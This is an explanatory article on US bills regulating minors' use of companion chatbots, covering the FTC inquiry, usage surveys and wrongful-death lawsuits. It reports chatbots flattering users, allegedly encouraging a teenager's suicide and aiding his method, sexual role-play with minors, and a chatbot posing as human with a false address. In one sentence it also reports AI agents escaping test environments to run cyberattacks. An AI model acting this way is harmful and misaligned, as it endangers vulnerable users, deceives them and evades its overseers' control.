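# Jon Husted's CHAT Act and the competing federal and state bills on chatbots and children

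## Companion chatbots, the harms alleged, and the FTC inquiry

US Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the CHAT Act, a bill on minors' use of AI chatbots, in September 2025. He followed it with a second version, the CHAT Act 2.0, in July 2026. Neither had become law by early December 2026. Both bills concern companion chatbots, which are AI systems meant to simulate friendship, romance or emotional support. Other members of Congress, state legislatures, bereaved families and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, have targeted the same products by other means.

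### What a companion chatbot is

On apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, a user picks or designs a character with a name and a temperament, then chats with it. A large language model, the same kind of program that runs ChatGPT, writes each of the character's messages based on a description of the character and the conversation so far. ChatGPT works in much the same way, except that its instructions describe a helpful assistant for any task. The difference between a companion and a general assistant therefore lies mostly in what the company built and advertised the product for, and it can disappear in use, because a lonely 15-year-old can treat a general assistant as a friend too.

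This makes it hard to define a companion chatbot in law. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025), the central document of the agency's inquiry, defines an AI companion as any generative AI program that can simulate human-like communication, and its examples include educational and professional advice. That definition covers almost every chatbot on the market. A law limited to chatbots "designed for companionship" would cover Replika but might not cover ChatGPT.

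When it announced the inquiry, the FTC (2025) observed that companies generally design these chatbots to communicate "like a friend or confidant", which may lead children and teenagers to trust them. Several features help to produce that effect. Memory lets a chatbot bring up something a child confided days earlier, so that separate chats feel like one relationship. A persona gives the child someone to be attached to. Chatbots also praise their users, partly because of how they are trained. Developers tune models on people's ratings of sample answers, and people tend to like agreement, so the models drift toward flattery and assent, which researchers call sycophancy. This is a nuisance in a homework helper, but it is more serious when a teenager describes a plan to hurt himself and needs somebody to disagree with him.

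FTC Commissioner Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, pointed to press reports that several companies' chatbots had acted out statutory rape scenarios with underage users. He also cited a report that Meta's internal guidance had allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

### How many minors use them

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, is the source of the best-known figure on teenagers' use of AI companions. The group surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 and found that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and 52 percent did so a few times a month or more. The questionnaire's definition included ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager used them as companions. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the study, told Education Week (2025) that some respondents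 might have confused companions with chatbots in general, but he thought the true number was still large.

A few months later, the Pew Research Center got much lower numbers when it asked what teenagers used chatbots for. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages between September 25 and October 9, 2025. It found that 64 percent used chatbots, but only 16 percent had ever used one for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. Use is unlikely to have fallen that far over one summer, so most of the gap must come from the wording. A boy who trades jokes with a pirate on Character.AI has used a "companion" by the first survey's definition, but in Pew's he may only be among the 47 percent who had used a chatbot for fun. Pew's 12 percent is the safer figure for how many teenagers relied on chatbots for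 emotional support in late 2025.

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the newest large survey, reaches younger children. It surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67 percent had used a chatbot, including 58 percent of those aged 9 to 12. Among the children who used any kind of AI, 37 percent had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or just under a third of the whole sample. About 13 percent of AI users did so at least weekly. Only 5 percent would take a personal problem to a chatbot first, while 56 percent would go to a trusted adult and 32 percent to a friend. Among children who rated their own happiness at 6 out of 10 or lower, however, 16 percent would go to a chatbot first.

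Loneliness was also more common among children who used AI daily, 54 percent of whom felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it rarely or never. Common Sense Media warns that a single survey cannot show whether AI use makes children lonely, lonely children seek out AI, or something else causes both. The Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress, says in *AI Chatbots and Mental Health* that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. That group includes adults aged 18 to 21.

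When Common Sense Media asked which AI tool children used most, 40 percent named ChatGPT, and no dedicated companion app was among the common answers. A law confined to companion apps would therefore miss much of what worries its sponsors. Many of the proposals also rely on parents, but only about half of the parents in Pew's survey believed that their teenager used chatbots. And of the 17 percent of young chatbot users who had seen something they felt was not OK for their age, only a third told a trusted adult.

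### The deaths and the lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in 2024, is one of two minors whose deaths are often cited in the debate. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the journalist Dupré (2026) describes his death as closely linked to a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI character. His mother sued the company, which settled her case and several similar ones in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

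Adam Raine was 16 when he took his own life on April 11, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a California court that August, relying on the long record of his conversations with ChatGPT. As Meador summarizes the complaint, they allege that the chatbot's replies fed and refined his suicidal thoughts, included the statement that he did not owe anyone his survival, and offered technical help with his method. Because the logs survive, the dispute will probably focus less on what ChatGPT wrote than on whether its messages caused the death and whether OpenAI is legally responsible for them.

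A third case involves an adult, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey whose concentration had suffered after a stroke. He was fatally injured on his way to meet a chatbot he believed was a real person. Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) described his case in a letter to the FTC, writing that the chatbot had repeatedly told him it was human and had given him a false address. A rule limited to minors would not have helped him, but a requirement that chatbots disclose that they are machines might have.

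The litigation has grown quickly. By June 2026, the legal news service MLex (2026) had counted at least 20 wrongful death cases against AI companies. In October, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt* (2026) reported that Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy the same month and proposed to sell its users' accounts and chat logs. According to Dupré, 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale. They say that 2.1 million of the accounts belong to minors.

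Twenty lawsuits show legislators that families blame chatbots for deaths, but they don't establish a rate of harm or what would have happened to the same teenagers without a chatbot. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a Washington technology think tank, warns against moral panic and argues for safeguards that address documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools. The warning is fair, but the companies hold much of the evidence that could document the harms. The FTC asked them for that evidence, which includes complaint files, tests, and records of who talks to which chatbots and for how long.

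### The FTC's inquiry

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (the owner of Character.AI), Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Elon Musk's X.AI. The commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders. Most of the seven run general assistants or social networks. The makers of the companion chatbots Replika and Nomi did not receive orders.

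The FTC sent the companies 6(b) orders, named for the section of the FTC Act that authorizes them. The agency can use such an order to demand information for a study without alleging that anyone broke the law, and a recipient may not simply decline. Each company had 45 days to file a report, sworn to by one of its officials, with narrative answers and internal documents going back in most cases to January 2022. The FTC invited the companies to negotiate narrower demands. It will publish confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so its eventual report may not show which company did what.

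The FTC's 23 demands go further than the press release suggests. Each company had to describe every method of age assurance it used or had considered, and explain why it had rejected any of them. Age assurance is any way of establishing a user's age, from a self-declared birth date to age verification, which checks the age against evidence such as an identity document, a payment record or a face scan. Each company also had to explain what happens when a user's messages suggest that the user is a child. On testing, the FTC wanted the assessments made before and after each release, and the safeguards the company had considered but rejected. Rejected safeguards matter legally because they can show that a company knew of a danger.

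The FTC also asked about the companies' financial motives. They had to report monthly revenue from each product by age group, any link they had drawn between revenue and the time users spend chatting, and whatever they had done to make sessions longer or more frequent. They had to list the 100 most popular characters for each age group and state how many minutes a day the heaviest users spend. The FTC separately asked about their decisions on how much sexual conversation to allow, including with minors. It also asked what data they collect and infer from conversations, how long they keep it, who buys or receives it, and whether a minor's parents can have it deleted.

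By early December 2026, fifteen months later, the public had seen none of the answers. The FTC had released no report, and no enforcement case had visibly come out of the study. Chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex in June 2026 that data was arriving, that the companies were cooperating and that he expected to release a report "sometime next year", meaning 2027. He said such studies usually take about five years and that he had kept the list of companies short so that the findings would not be out of date when released.

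An early enforcement case was also unlikely. Meador had written at the outset that if the facts showed violations, the FTC "should not hesitate to act", but Ferguson preferred to wait, saying, "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement." He hoped the report would give Congress and the states firmer evidence than anecdotes on which to base laws. The FTC also has an AI investigation under way that is separate from the companion study. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over risks to consumers, after those two companies had reported that AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

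### How a bill advances, and who can enforce the law

A new Senate bill goes first to a committee, where most bills stop. If the chair schedules a markup, the members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. There, a single objection can block passage by unanimous consent, the fast route. Otherwise, ending debate ordinarily takes 60 of the 100 votes. The House must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. Committee approval is weak evidence that a bill will pass. In April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, but MLex reported that committee members acknowledged it faced an uphill battle. Bills also expire with the two-year Congress that considered them, and the present one ends on January 3, 2027. If Ferguson keeps to his schedule, his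 report will almost certainly come too late for any chatbot bill now pending.

Existing law already gives the FTC some authority over chatbot companies. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive practices, which are claims or omissions that mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It also forbids unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. Ferguson has relied mainly on deception in AI cases. That approach works against a company that advertises its chatbot as safe for teenagers while knowing it is not, but works poorly if the company makes no promises. The FTC also cannot usually collect a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5. Congress can allow first-violation penalties under a new statute by providing that a breach of it counts as a breach of an FTC rule.

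The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires an online service to get verifiable parental consent before it collects personal data from a child under 13. The service must obtain that consent by a method reasonably designed to show that it comes from the parent. The Act does not cover teenagers or regulate what a chatbot may say.

State attorneys general enforce their own states' consumer protection laws, many of which resemble Section 5 but allow penalties for a first violation. They can also enforce a federal statute if Congress authorizes it. Private citizens can sue under a statute only if it gives them a private right of action, though they can still bring ordinary negligence or product liability claims, as the bereaved families have. Without waiting for the FTC, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. On October 14, eight more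 attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated suits against the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the claims echo those that states settled with Meta in August.

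## The CHAT Act and the CHAT Act 2.0

Ohio's governor appointed Jon Husted to the US Senate in January 2025 to fill the seat JD Vance had left to become vice president. Husted had been speaker of the Ohio House, secretary of state and lieutenant governor (Stevenson, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats’ Senate chances*, 2026). When he introduced the CHAT Act that September, he said that America had to lead the world in AI, but that adults, including "corporate creators", had a responsibility to protect children from chatbots that expose them to explicit content or encourage harmful behavior. His office cited a Texas case in which it said a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged a teenager to kill his parents because they restricted his screen time (*Husted leads bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots, sexual content*, 2025).

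Husted said he wrote the bill "to help parents keep their kids safe". That is a fair description, because most of the first version's rules concern who may use a chatbot and what parents are told. It does little to change how a chatbot behaves with a child.

### The first version, S. 2714

The U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* (2025) covers AI software whose "primary purpose" is simulating "interpersonal or emotional interaction, friendship, companionship, or therapeutic communication". It applies to anyone who owns or operates such software or makes it available in the United States, whatever the size of the business. It is unclear whether the definition covers general assistants, because "primary purpose" suggests that it doesn't, but almost every chatbot simulates interpersonal interaction. The bill also doesn't specify whether the company's purpose counts or the user's.

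The CHAT Act would require everyone who uses a companion chatbot to have an account. On the day the law took effect, a year after enactment, companies would have to freeze all existing accounts, including those of adults. To unfreeze an account, the user would have to provide age information that the company could verify by "a commercially available method or process that is reasonably designed to ensure accuracy". New users would face the same check at sign-up. An unchecked birth date would not be enough, but a company could not tell from the bill whether a face scan or a credit card would be. Sparzynski and Frei (2025), in *Breaking Down The CHAT Act*, call the standard vague for this reason. The FTC would have 180 days after enactment to issue guidance.

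If the check showed that a user was under 18, the company would have to link the account to a verified parental account and obtain verifiable parental consent before letting the minor use the chatbot. It would also have to block minors from any companion chatbot that engages in sexually explicit communication. This rule would apply to the whole chatbot, so a company that allows sexual role-play for adults would have to exclude minors or build them a separate version.

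Companies would have to monitor conversations for suicidal ideation, inform the child's parent immediately, and show both parent and child the contact details of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. The bill makes no exception to parental notification for cases where the parent is the source of the danger. These requirements would not apply to an adult's suicidal messages, because the bill defines suicidal ideation as something a minor expresses. Husted's office, however, said that chatbots would display the contact details if "any user" discussed suicide or self-harm.

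Adults would get one protection. At the start of every conversation, and at least every 60 minutes after that, a popup would tell users that they are not talking to a human.

A violation would count as a breach of an FTC rule, so the agency could seek civil penalties for a first offense. State attorneys general could also sue for injunctions or damages on behalf of their residents, though not against a company the FTC was already suing over the same violation. Families would get no private right of action.

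The bill also has a safe harbor, which would protect a company from liability if it showed that it had relied in good faith on the age information users gave it, followed the FTC's guidance, and reasonably conformed to accepted standards for age verification. This defense would apply to any violation of the Act, so a company with careful age checks that failed to alert a parent could invoke it, unless the failure also departed from the guidance. The FTC could not sue a company just for ignoring the guidance, but the company would lose this defense.

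### The second version, S. 5154

Husted introduced the *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* in the U.S. Senate on July 28, 2026, with Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, as cosponsor. To count as a companion under the new definition, software must simulate a relationship "across multiple interactions". The definition excludes software that can neither remember a user nor follow a conversation, as well as chatbots built for a narrow task such as customer service, business operations or research. A standalone voice assistant is exempt if it does not sustain relationships and is not designed to elicit emotion. Video game characters are exempt only if they cannot talk about anything except the game. The bill also covers chatbots for education and tutoring, which the first version did not mention.

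The U.S. Senate text then sorts the covered chatbots into three tiers, according to what companies market them for or what people "reasonably" use them for. The rules for minors differ by tier:

| | Tier I: education | Tier II: companionship | Tier III: therapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access for minors | Yes | Yes | Only under a licensed professional's supervision |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start, then every 3 hours | At the start, then every 60 minutes | At the start, then every 60 minutes |
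| Reminder to take a break | None | Every 90 minutes | Every 60 minutes |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Response to suicidal messages | Alert to parent | Alert to parent, referral to the 988 crisis line | Alert to parent, referral to the 988 line and to licensed professionals |

Some chatbots may not fit neatly into the tiers in the table. A tier I chatbot must be incapable of offering companionship, but a tutor built on a large language model will usually respond kindly to a child who says she is lonely. Such a tutor might not qualify for tier I, or for tier II, which requires companionship to be the chatbot's main purpose. It would then have only the duties common to all tiers. The boundary between tiers II and III is also unclear, because tier II excludes any chatbot that people use for "quasi-therapeutic support". Teenagers who tell a companion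 app about their depression are using it for something close to that, and if enough of them do so, the app could end up in tier III. The FTC could clarify the boundaries, since version 2.0 expressly allows it to write binding rules.

The largest addition in the CHAT Act 2.0 is a set of duties for every company. Each would have to take "reasonable measures" to stop its chatbot from encouraging or normalizing suicide, self-harm or physical violence, and from claiming to be a licensed health professional. With minors, the company would also have to prevent sexually explicit talk, simulated romance and emotional dependency, and keep the chatbot from pretending to be human. The first bill would have allowed a chatbot to act as a 15-year-old's boyfriend if a parent consented and the chatbot avoided sexual content.

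The ban on memory in tier II targets a feature that helps make a companion feel like a friend. It is stricter than the rule the Senate Commerce Committee chose a week later for the Youth AI Privacy Act, which sets a 30-day limit that parents can extend, as Casper (2026) reports in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills*. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, argued that parents should be able to allow longer memory because it helps with language learning, for example. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory put children at risk, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*. Husted and Kim's tiers partly meet Cruz's point, since a language tutor in tier I could keep its memory, but parents could not lift the ban in tier II. A company could still keep information it needed to comply with the Act,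 which might let it retain a record of an earlier suicidal message.

Therapy chatbots may not diagnose minors, make treatment decisions for them, or act as a standalone provider of mental health care. Chatbots in tiers II and III may not offer minors crisis counseling, so they must refer a suicidal teenager to someone else. The bill requires professional supervision in tier III but does not define it, so it could mean a psychologist who reads every conversation or one who approves the app and checks in once a month.

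Sen. Jon Husted's office, in *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026), lists "pre-deployment risk assessments" among the safeguards for higher-risk chatbots. Sen. Andy Kim's office makes the same claim in *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children* (2026). The bill contains no such requirement. The closest provision is a risk management program for tier III, with written policies under which employees monitor the chatbots, become familiar with crisis de-escalation and keep records. A company could do all of that without testing the product before release, though skipping testing would be unwise given its duty to take reasonable measures. The bill also orders a federal study of harms and annual FTC reports, but neither would delay a launch.

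The CHAT Act 2.0 also adds rules on minors' data, whereas the first bill protected only the information that companies collected for age checks. Companies could not use minors' conversations, inferred moods or behavior to target advertising at them. They could not sell, share or transfer a minor's data to a third party without verifiable parental consent, and the bill makes no exception for a bankruptcy sale like the one Character.AI's owner proposed in October. Minors would also get a simple way to delete their conversation history.

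### What Husted and Kim loosened

The second version replaces age verification with what it calls "age assurance". A person opening an account must give an age and a date of birth, but no provision expressly requires the company to check either. The duty also applies only to people "seeking to establish an account", so, read literally, it would not cover existing users. Kim had introduced a separate bill on age reporting, the Digital Age Assurance Act, earlier in July. He may have expected that bill to set stricter requirements, though his office's announcement does not say so.

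The CHAT Act 2.0 also drops the requirement for parental consent to open an account, though a company would need verifiable consent to sell a child's data. The minor or a parent must provide a parent's contact information, and the company must turn on controls that let the parent monitor and limit use. The company does not have to confirm that the contact information belongs to a parent.

Version 2.0 would require the hourly notice only for minors, whereas the original bill also covered adults. It also drops the safe harbor and would give companies 180 days to prepare instead of a year. Losing the safe harbor may not matter much to companies, since it would mainly have protected them when an age check went wrong.

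### One teenager, three chatbots

Suppose a 15-year-old girl talks to Replika most evenings, uses ChatGPT for homework and sometimes for company, and has downloaded an app marketed as an AI therapist.

Under the first bill, Replika's owner would have to freeze the girl's account until she proved her age. Her mother would then have to open a verified account of her own and consent. The girl could not use a chatbot that engaged in sexually explicit communication, even with her mother's permission. Once she had access, she would see the hourly notice, and her mother would get an alert if the girl wrote about hurting herself. The bill would allow the chatbot to remember everything she told it.

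Under version 2.0, she would enter her birth date and her mother's email address. Replika would have to start each conversation without memory of earlier ones, avoid playing her boyfriend and suggest a break every 90 minutes. If she entered 1995 as her birth year, the app would treat her as an adult, and she would keep only the protections that apply to everyone, such as the duty to keep the chatbot from encouraging suicide. She could also try to cheat under the first bill, perhaps with her mother's driver's license, but that takes more effort than typing a false year.

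ChatGPT probably falls outside both bills, because companionship is not its primary purpose. Version 2.0 does not exempt it outright, since a general assistant is not a "highly specialized and narrow" tool. A regulator might argue that teenagers' actual use brings it under the bill, but that argument would be weak, because a product must "exist" for education or companionship before its tier matters. The gap is serious because more children name ChatGPT as their main AI tool than any other.

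Version 2.0 is stricter about the therapy app. The first bill would treat the app like Replika, so the girl could use it alone once her mother agreed. If she gave her real age, the second bill would keep her from using it unless a licensed professional supervised her.

### The case against age checks, and the case for them

On September 16, 2025, a coalition of advocacy groups urged Cruz and Cantwell to reject the first bill. The letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition outlines concerns over the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act* (2025), focuses on privacy. The groups argued that age verification usually means scanning an identity document or a face, that companies would store the scans, and that thieves would eventually get them. Parents would have to hand over more data to prove they were the child's guardians. The coalition cited a 2024 breach at Outabox, a facial recognition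 company, that exposed more than a million records, and the dating-story app TeaOnHer, where journalists found users' driver's licenses within about ten minutes. Sparzynski and Frei add a closer parallel, a breach of identity photos that users had submitted for age checks on the chat platform Discord.

These risks are real, and small chatbot companies may be especially bad at managing them. The coalition did not discuss the bill's limit on collecting and storing age data, which allows only what is "strictly necessary" to verify age, obtain consent or keep compliance records. That limit would reduce the risks but not remove them, because companies could still store data for compliance records.

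The letter also predicts that people would evade the checks. After Britain began requiring age checks online, Proton VPN, a service that can disguise a user's location, reported a 1,400 percent surge in registrations. The figure shows that many people wanted to avoid the checks, but not how many of them were children. Ambrose also considers age verification one of the ineffective methods that legislators have carried over from social media, and prefers parental controls.

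But parental controls on a child's account also depend on the company knowing that the user is a child, as does every protection for minors in either CHAT Act. This is the best argument for verification, because a teenager can easily enter a false birth date. Count on Mothers, an advocacy group that Husted's office quoted in support of the first bill, reported that mothers overwhelmingly favor requiring platforms to verify age. That is evidence that the idea is popular, but not that the checks work.

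Consumer Choice Center, which signed the coalition's letter, has made a First Amendment argument that the letter does not. Its *The CHAT Act* warns that people speak less freely online when they have to identify themselves. Sparzynski and Frei add that the bill restricts sexual conversation, which may be protected speech, and that its hourly notice forces companies to display a message. They think the bill's purpose of protecting children might be enough for courts to uphold it, and note that it is disputed whether the First Amendment protects AI-generated text at all. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* makes similar objections to the CHATBOT Act, Cruz's bill on family accounts.

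The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* somewhat helps supporters of age checks. The Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. It reasoned that states may keep children away from material that is obscene for them, and that asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do so. Cruz cited the ruling in support of a similar federal bill on pornography sites, in remarks published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

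Some of a companion chatbot's output may be sexual, but much of it concerns school, friends or make-believe, and the first CHAT Act would put all of it behind an age check. A court could well apply a stricter test than the Supreme Court did in *Paxton*. Joel Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, is more optimistic about such laws. Discussing the GUARD Act, which would ban minors from companion chatbots, he told Medill that the companies have "more of a diluted" speech interest than social media platforms do. Even if he is right, their adult users still have an interest in talking without showing identification.

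Version 2.0 drops verification, which answers most of the privacy objections. It also addresses some of the complaints about breadth. The coalition had warned that the first bill could cover Siri, customer support chats and game characters. Husted's office says the new exclusions for customer service and game bots respond to industry concerns. But small companies are not exempt, and would have to publish and follow evidence-based crisis protocols if they offered a companion or therapy chatbot.

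The second version may be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than the first. It removes the identity check but regulates far more of what a chatbot can write. The duty to prevent chatbots from "normalizing" physical violence has no age limit, so it could affect an adult who writes a war story with a companion chatbot. "Emotional dependency" is also hard to define in advance, and a company unsure what counts might make its chatbot colder to every minor.

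### What happened to the bills

The Senate sent both bills to the Commerce Committee, and by early December 2026 the public record showed no further progress for either. The committee held a markup on children's online safety on August 5, eight days after Husted and Kim introduced version 2.0. Its agenda, *Executive Session 24* (2026), lists five bills, including the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act, but neither CHAT Act. Late introduction cannot fully explain why version 2.0 was left out, because the committee took up a bill on AI toys, S. 5171, with a higher number. The committee also added two amendments from Kim to the CHATBOT Act, so Husted's cosponsor was already working on a rival bill.

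Husted lost his seat on November 3 to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and former senator. The Associated Press called the race that night, as Jackson (2026) reported in *Democrat Sherrod Brown defeats GOP's Jon Husted in Ohio Senate race*. Brown led 48.5 percent to 46.6 with 88 percent of the estimated vote counted, according to Stevenson. Husted's term ends on December 15 under Ohio law, and the secretary of state intends to let him serve all of it, according to the Marietta Times' *Ohio’s US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington* (2026). In *Answering your questions*, Brown (2026) says he expects to take office then if the Senate is in session, and otherwise on January 3.

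Husted's defeat does not formally end either bill, because a bill can remain pending after its sponsor leaves office. Both bills will expire when the Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers act first. Kim could reintroduce version 2.0 under a new number in the next Congress. The first version, which would freeze accounts and require verification of parents, had no cosponsor when Husted introduced it, so another senator would have to take it up.

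## Other federal approaches: a ban, a duty of care, and liability

The GUARD Act would bar minors from using companion chatbots, while both CHAT Acts would let teenagers use them under certain conditions. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, the month after Husted's first bill. By May 2026 it had 20 sponsors, not including Husted.

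### A ban: the GUARD Act

The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), as approved by the Judiciary Committee, defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or an emotional interaction with the user. The chatbot must also either (1) show persistent affection or take part in exchanges where the user discloses emotions, or (2) keep up a persona and present itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

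Replika and Character.AI easily fit this definition, and ChatGPT might too, depending on the conversation. If a 15-year-old tells ChatGPT about her parents' divorce every evening and gets sympathetic replies, she may be using an AI companion under the GUARD Act. ChatGPT probably falls outside both CHAT Acts because Husted's bills, unlike the GUARD Act, define a companion by the product's main purpose.

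The GUARD Act's age check resembles the one in the first CHAT Act, including the freeze on existing accounts, which would begin 180 days after enactment. Only users who proved they were adults would get their accounts back. A company could rely on a government identity document, or on age information held by a bank, an app store or the maker of the user's phone, if that information came from such a document. It could also use another commercially reasonable method, but not a typed birth date alone. It would have to repeat the check periodically, and it could not sell or share the data. A parent could not consent on a child's behalf.

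Other parts of the bill cover all chatbots open to the public, except narrow single-purpose tools. At the start of each conversation, a chatbot would have to disclose that it is not human and does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. It could never claim to be a person or a licensed professional.

The bill would also create two federal crimes, each punishable by a fine of up to $250,000. The first is offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second concerns chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to kill or injure themselves or to commit imminent violence. Recklessness matters because a company rarely intends such conversations, but its own tests may show that they happen.

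Under the GUARD Act, the US Attorney General would enforce the age checks, the disclosures and the ban, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation. State attorneys general could seek only court orders to stop violations, whereas under the first CHAT Act they could also seek damages. The GUARD Act would give families no right to sue.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026. Cruz voted for it, the Miami Herald reported, although he had introduced his own chatbot bill days earlier. A House companion bill also appeared on April 30, according to the Office of Rep. Blake Moore (2026).

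According to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, the main objection is that the bill's broad language could keep children from using chatbots for homework or customer service. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, predicted that companies facing large fines "won't parse small distinctions" and would simply block minors.

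EFF published that criticism three days before the vote, when the bill still required age checks for every chatbot. The committee then limited the checks to companion chatbots, as Roll Call reported. It also narrowed the crime concerning sexual content, which had covered any chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations. These changes address much of the objection about homework, but the incentive EFF described remains, because a company can't be sure that its homework helper won't count as a companion once a child starts confiding in it.

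The sponsors reply that the danger is serious enough to justify the bill, since chatbots have had sexual exchanges with minors and encouraged some to kill themselves. An effective age check would have kept Sewell Setzer, who killed himself at 14, off Character.AI. Adam Raine, who also killed himself, used ChatGPT, which may not count as a companion under the bill, so his case would depend more on the bill's criminal provision on suicide. That provision originally covered a chatbot that "encourages" or "promotes" suicide, but the amended text requires the chatbot to solicit, induce or coerce it. A chatbot that gave a boy technical help without urging him on might do none of these.

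### A duty of care: the Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act, or KOSA, would let minors keep using online platforms but require the platforms to use reasonable care in their design. Blumenthal sponsors it with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Husted is one of its 75 cosponsors. The Senate passed an earlier version 91–3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House.

The Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists the harms that platforms would have to prevent and mitigate, including suicidal behavior, eating disorders, sexual exploitation, compulsive use, and clinically diagnosable depression or anxiety linked to compulsive use. The law would not prescribe a fix for each harm. If an endless video feed kept 14-year-olds awake until 3 a.m., the question would be whether a reasonable company would have designed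 the feed differently.

KOSA probably does not cover most companion chatbots. As introduced in May 2025, it applied to online platforms, video games, messaging apps and video streaming services. It defined an online platform as a service that mainly provides a community forum for user-generated content, and a private conversation with Replika is not a forum. Lawyers could argue that a chatbot app is a messaging app, but that seems a stretch because the user is not messaging another person. KOSA is more likely to cover chatbots inside social networks. Instagram is plainly a covered platform, and the duty of care applies to any design feature, so it could reach a chatbot that Meta builds into Instagram.

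The CHAT Act 2.0 would partly fill this gap by requiring "reasonable measures" against encouraging suicide or emotional dependency, which is much like a duty of care for companion chatbots.

On June 29, 2026, the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, which has a section called "Kids Online Safety" but no duty of care. Platforms would instead need reasonable policies and procedures against four harms: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, the sale or use of drugs and similar products, and financial harm from deception. Suicide, eating disorders and compulsive use are not on the list, but platforms would have to limit features that encourage compulsive use by minors. A week before the vote, Blumenthal called the revised House text "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). Blackburn told the Commerce Committee in August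 that it was "toothless", Casper reported.

That criticism is too harsh in one respect, because the House section's knowledge requirement may be easier to prove. The section applies when a platform knew "or should have known" that a user was a minor, while the Senate bill requires actual knowledge or knowledge "fairly implied" by objective circumstances. The House section also gives parents and teenagers controls over private messages, which the Senate bill does not mention. According to the Congressional Research Service, the section would also have an outside auditor examine each platform every year, with the results going to the FTC. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the House package.

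The House section is even less likely than KOSA to cover chatbots, because it applies only to services whose main purpose is sharing user-made content and whose users can search for and follow one another. The package deals with chatbots separately. The text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published a week before the vote defines a chatbot as a consumer AI system that converses in natural language, which is broad enough to include ChatGPT.

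David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Liu that KOSA would let the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors. KOSA's supporters can answer that the duty concerns design features rather than what people post. That answer is weaker for chatbots, because designing one largely means shaping what it writes. EFF adds that the duty would push platforms toward age checks. The House and Senate texts both explicitly avoid requiring such checks, but the Congressional Research Service expects that some companies might verify ages anyway to ensure they comply.

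### Parental controls and limits on memory

The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA by voice vote on August 5, 2026, along with the CHATBOT Act, the Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill ordering a study of AI toys. A fifth bill, on age checks for pornography sites, won 15–13 but needed another vote because too few senators had attended in person.

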